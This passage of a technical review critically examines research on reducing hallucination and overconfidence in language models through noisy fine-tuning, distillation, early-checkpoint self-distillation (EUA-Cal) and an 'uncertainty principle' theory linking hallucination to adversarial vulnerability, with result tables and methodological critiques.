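
The first loss term is the ordinary loss without noise. The second penalises differences between the model's noisy predictions and a temperature-softened version of its noise-free predictions. The third penalises differences between two noisy runs on the same text.

Khadangi and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 832 simple questions with short answers, all written by xAI's Grok 3. Each model then gave five answers to each of 208 similar questions, and Grok 3 graded the answers for hallucination. Higher scores in the table are better. The last two columns cover every noise setting with a score in the paper, 13 for Mistral and four for each of the other models.

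| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With noise, range | With noise, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 26.4% | 28.8% | 30.2–36.6% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.6% | 54.0% | 52.4–55.8% | 54.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.6% | 47.6% | 43.8–54.6% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.0% | 66.4% | 65.6–70.2% | 68.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.6% | 77.2% | 74.4–78.4% | 76.2% |

Fine-tuning with noise scored better than ordinary fine-tuning in 15 of the 29 settings and worse in 14. Noise always helped the smallest model, but it made Mistral, the largest, worse in ten of 13 settings. Ordinary fine-tuning had lowered Gemma's score, and on average noise only restored it to its level before fine-tuning.

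The paper emphasises the best setting for each model, but the researchers chose these settings using the same 208 questions they used to evaluate them, which favours fine-tuning with noise. Mistral's best setting beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.2 points, or two to three questions out of 208. The paper also highlights a rise from 93.3% to 100% on Mistral's medical questions. The scores in that category are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so it probably contains six questions, and the rise is two answers out of 30.

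The significance tests can't show whether hallucination scores improved, because they detect any change in the distribution. All 13 Mistral settings produced significant results, including the ten that scored below ordinary fine-tuning.

The setting with the best hallucination results could also harm other abilities. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it lowered Gemma's score for following instructions from 37.5 to 29.2 and its mathematics score from 4.7 to 2.2.

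Where fine-tuning with noise scored better than ordinary fine-tuning, the noise may not be the cause, because ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the second and third parts of the loss. A run with the same loss but no noise would have helped separate these effects. Without noise, the second part would still train the model towards softer versions of its own predictions, much like label smoothing.

Khadangi and colleagues suggest that noise reduces overconfidence, but they measured the entropy of the models' outputs, not their calibration. Noisy fine-tuning raised entropy in Qwen and Gemma but lowered it in Llama 3B and Mistral. Some noise settings improved the hallucination score in all four models, so the improvement doesn't seem to require less confident outputs. The test questions contained no deliberate errors or garbled words, so the experiment doesn't show whether training with internal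 noise helps with noisy text.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Label smoothing softens every target by the same amount. In knowledge distillation, a larger "teacher" model instead supplies a separate probability for each possible word. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, used it to reduce hallucination. They argue that ordinary targets cause overconfidence because they mark one word as right and every alternative as wrong. After "The student did well in", for example, "physics" and "maths" are both reasonable, but the training text contains only one of them. This is more of a problem in fine-tuning, where the model can memorise a small number of examples, than in pretraining, where the same kind of target tends to produce calibrated probabilities.

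Distillation adds a second loss, with weight $\alpha$, that compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's. Apart from a change in the overall scale of the loss, this is the same as training towards a single mixed target:

$$\text{target} = \frac{\text{ordinary target} + \alpha \times \text{teacher's probabilities}}{1+\alpha}.$$

If the next word in the text is "physics" and the teacher gives it a probability of 40%, the word's target probability is 99.4% at $\alpha = 0.01$, 70% at $\alpha = 1$ and 45% at $\alpha = 10$.

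Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three student models on Dolly, a general collection of instructions and responses, each with a larger teacher from the same family. The students then summarised news articles from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. One measure used a separate model to check whether each article supported its summary. The other, the factual rate, predicts hallucination from how much attention a student gives to the article compared with the words it has already generated. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the largest distillation weight for each student. Higher scores are better.

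| Student and articles | Consistency with the article | Factual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, CNN/Daily Mail | 86.3% → 87.7% | 94.8% → 93.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, XSum | 73.8% → 76.2% | 91.2% → 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CNN/Daily Mail | 93.5% → 93.8% | 80.7% → 78.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, XSum | 79.2% → 80.9% | 59.1% → 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CNN/Daily Mail | 92.3% → 92.5% | 89.5% → 90.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, XSum | 76.0% → 77.6% | 71.6% → 73.6% |

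Consistency rose in all six comparisons, but the factual rate fell in three. Half of the 12 differences are smaller than the standard deviation across ordinary runs with different learning rates and batch sizes. Nguyen and colleagues regard the factual rate as the more specific measure of hallucination, so its decreases are harder to dismiss.

The summaries printed in the paper also show how hard it is to judge hallucination. The source article reports that the rugby player Josh Strauss is joining the English club Sale Sharks. The ordinary Qwen student's summary left this out and gave a history of the club instead. The distilled student's summary described the transfer but added that Strauss had signed a "two-year contract", which the article doesn't mention. The paper calls this addition a minor refinement, although it is a hallucination by the paper's own definition.

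The small improvements in consistency may also have little to do with overconfidence. A larger teacher usually writes better summaries, and its probabilities pass on some of that ability. The Llama 2 student even trained on responses its teacher had written. Comparing distillation with plain label smoothing of similar strength would show how much the teacher's knowledge mattered. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that distillation reduces overconfidence, but they don't measure calibration when comparing the trained models. On multiple-choice science questions, the distilled students were about as accurate as the ordinary ones. The researchers did not test noisy inputs or count false statements in text the students wrote without a source document.

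### Using an earlier version of the model as the teacher

A model can also learn from its own earlier probabilities. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that the ECE of two image networks and Llama3-8B reached its minimum early in training or fine-tuning, then rose while accuracy improved only slightly. This result agrees with Guo and colleagues' explanation that overconfidence develops late in training.

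Their method, EUA-Cal, keeps a copy of the model from this early stage, chosen with held-out questions. The early copy supplies two sets of softened targets for the main training run. The first is simply its probabilities $p^{\text{early}}$ for each training example. For the second, the program averages the early model's internal signals for each label, giving more weight to examples that the model classified confidently. It then measures how closely each example's signals match these averages and turns the similarities into probabilities $q$. As with distillation, the combined loss is equivalent to training towards a mixed target:

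$$\text{target} = \frac{y + \alpha\,p^{\text{early}} + \beta\,q}{1+\alpha+\beta},$$

where $y$ gives the correct answer 100%. Xie and colleagues recommend values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose both are 0.3, and both sets of probabilities give the correct answer 60%. Its target is then 85%. If they give it 99%, the target is 99.6%. Unlike label smoothing, the method lowers the target much more for questions on which the early model was unsure.

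In one experiment, Llama3-8B was fine-tuned on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, then tested on harder science questions (ARC-Challenge), another science set (SciQ) and questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA). The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE). The distillation method uses a group of calibrated models as the teacher. IB-EDL interprets the model's scores as amounts of evidence and discourages excessive amounts during training.

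| Fine-tuning method | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | SciQ | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.54% | 18.25% | 6.72% | 25.42% |
| Label smoothing | 3.83% | 18.69% | 4.98% | 21.82% |
| Distillation | 3.79% | 16.55% | 5.17% | 21.84% |
| IB-EDL | 2.53% | 11.14% | 3.17% | 16.05% |
| EUA-Cal | 1.67% | 9.25% | 2.50% | 12.48% |

EUA-Cal reduced ECE on all four sets and roughly halved it on the two hardest. It had the lowest ECE in every column except SciQ, where an older version of IB-EDL reached 2.32%. But its ECE was more than seven times as high on CommonsenseQA as on the familiar questions. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.6%, or about two more wrong answers per 100 questions.

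Xie and colleagues cite *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), by Huang, Lu and Zeng, among other works, as evidence that methods designed for other networks can also calibrate language models during fine-tuning. In their own experiments, label smoothing helped on familiar questions, but on ARC-Challenge it did not improve ECE and lowered accuracy to 76.2%. An amount of smoothing that suits one set of questions may be too weak for a harder set.

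Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge itself gave an accuracy of 81.3% and an ECE of 17.2%. ECE that comes only from overconfidence can't exceed the error rate, which was 18.7%, so the model must have been almost certain of nearly every answer, including the wrong ones. EUA-Cal reduced ECE to 3.6%, while accuracy fell only to 80.9%.

With a later copy of the model as the teacher, ECE was 9.7% instead of 3.6% on ARC-Challenge, and 6.6% on ARC-Easy, no better than ordinary fine-tuning. The later copy was more accurate on held-out questions but worse calibrated. This suggests that the improvement comes from the early model's uncertainty rather than from greater knowledge in the teacher.

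The main comparisons leave out temperature scaling, although the labelled questions that EUA-Cal needs for choosing the early copy could also be used to fit a temperature. Xie and colleagues cite Ovadia and colleagues to argue that corrections made after training work poorly under distribution shift. But in that benchmark, temperature scaling still reduced the median ECE on corrupted photographs compared with a plain network, so it could have reduced ECE here too.

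Xie and colleagues also tested EUA-Cal on photographs with noise, blur and other corruptions, where its ECE was lower than most other methods' at every severity level. Their questions for Llama3-8B covered new subjects but contained no added typing errors. The model also had to choose one of the given answers, so the experiment didn't measure false statements in free writing or how letting the model abstain would affect results. Their tables for Llama3-8B don't show whether confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, which would determine how useful confidence is for deciding when to abstain.

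### A common theory of attacks and hallucination

In *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) claim that hallucination and vulnerability to adversarial attack are opposite results of the same mathematical limit. If they are right, a single measurement could identify both images that are easy to attack and prompts likely to cause hallucination.

They take an input $x$, which may be an image or the embeddings of a prompt, and look at how the loss $L$ changes along one direction $u$. Their central inequality is

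$$\Delta m^{*}\,\Delta p \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

They interpret $\Delta m^*$ as the width of the region that contains the difficult examples, and $\Delta p$ as how much the loss's sensitivity to small changes varies there. Training an image classifier to be accurate narrows this region, so sensitivity has to increase, and the classifier becomes easy to attack. They argue that hallucination in a language model occurs at the other extreme, where the prompt has too little influence and many continuations remain possible.

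The inequality comes from quantum mechanics, where it limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum. To apply it, Zhang and colleagues turn the loss into an artificial wave,

$$\psi(x) = A(x)\,e^{iL(x)}, \qquad A(x) = \frac{|L(x)|}{\sqrt{\int L(x')^2\,dx'}}.$$

Position is then the input's coordinate along $u$, and $\Delta p$ is the spread of the momentum operator, $-i\,\partial_u$. The inequality holds for any wave that meets its mathematical assumptions, whether or not the loss comes from a trained network.

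It also says less about sensitivity than the interpretation suggests. Working out $\Delta p$ for this wave gives

$$(\Delta p)^2 = \text{Var}(\partial_u L) + \int (\partial_u A)^2\,dx.$$

Only the first term measures variation in the loss's sensitivity, while the second describes how the weighting $A$ changes between inputs. If we multiply every loss by 0.01, $A$ stays the same, and the first term falls by a factor of 10,000. The inequality still holds, so it sets no minimum for the first term. The inequality alone therefore doesn't imply the claimed trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

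The derivation also assumes that the wave vanishes at the edges of the input space, but an ordinary loss doesn't. If a single pixel can range from 0 to 1 and the loss is constant, position has a spread of about 0.29 and the wave's slope is zero everywhere, so the product is zero instead of at least one half.

The experiments don't measure either side of the inequality directly. They use a simpler quantity, the absolute cosine between the input and the gradient of the loss:

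$$c = \frac{|x\cdot\nabla_x L|}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert}.$$

In image classifiers, $c$ was higher on average for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. Zhang and colleagues then tried to lower it during training by finding images that the classifier misclassified or classified with very high uncertainty, and replacing the pixels that contributed most to $c$ with random values. A second version added a penalty on widely spread scores. The table gives the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

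| Training | Clean | PGD | Stronger attack on the loss | Attack on score gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TRADES (a form of adversarial training) | 74.6% | 44.1% | 43.9% | 42.3% |
| Pixel replacement | 85.3% | 77.6% | 77.0% | 1.3% |
| Pixel replacement and penalty | 87.6% | 62.7% | 36.9% | 43.3% |

Accuracy with pixel replacement fell to 1.3% when the attack targeted the gaps between scores, although the method had looked very effective before that. Attackers can choose whichever attack works best, so this network is hardly more secure than the ordinary one. The network with the added penalty was 36.9% accurate under the most effective of the three attacks, compared with 42.3% for TRADES, but it was much more accurate on clean images. Zhang and colleagues present these methods as tests of the theory, not as complete defences.

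For language, they tested one model with 7 billion weights on 500 university-level mathematics problems. They calculated $c$ from the prompt alone, and five other language models judged the answers. Low values of $c$ predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.69 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.79). A simple measure of confidence, the average gap between the model's scores on the prompt, reached 0.685. The loss on the prompt had an AUROC of 0.35, which would become 0.65 if its direction were reversed. The new measure was little better than these existing ones, which don't depend on the theory. The judges also counted wrong final answers as hallucinations if the model presented them confidently, so the test partly measures ordinary mistakes in mathematics.

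In a second test, the program chose one of five wordings for each of 100 problems. Choosing the wording with the highest $c$ led to one of the best answers 83% of the time. Choosing by entropy, which was close to chance at predicting hallucination, led to one 77% of the time. Several wordings often tied for best, so even a poor method could score well.

The theory is also hard to refute, because a high $c$ is a bad sign in images but a low $c$ is a bad sign in prompts. The two values don't measure quite the same thing. For images, the loss compares the classifier's output with the correct label, while for prompts it measures how well the model predicts the wording of the question. Zhang and colleagues did not measure calibration or ordinary image noise in these experiments, or train a language model to raise $c$ and then count its false statements.
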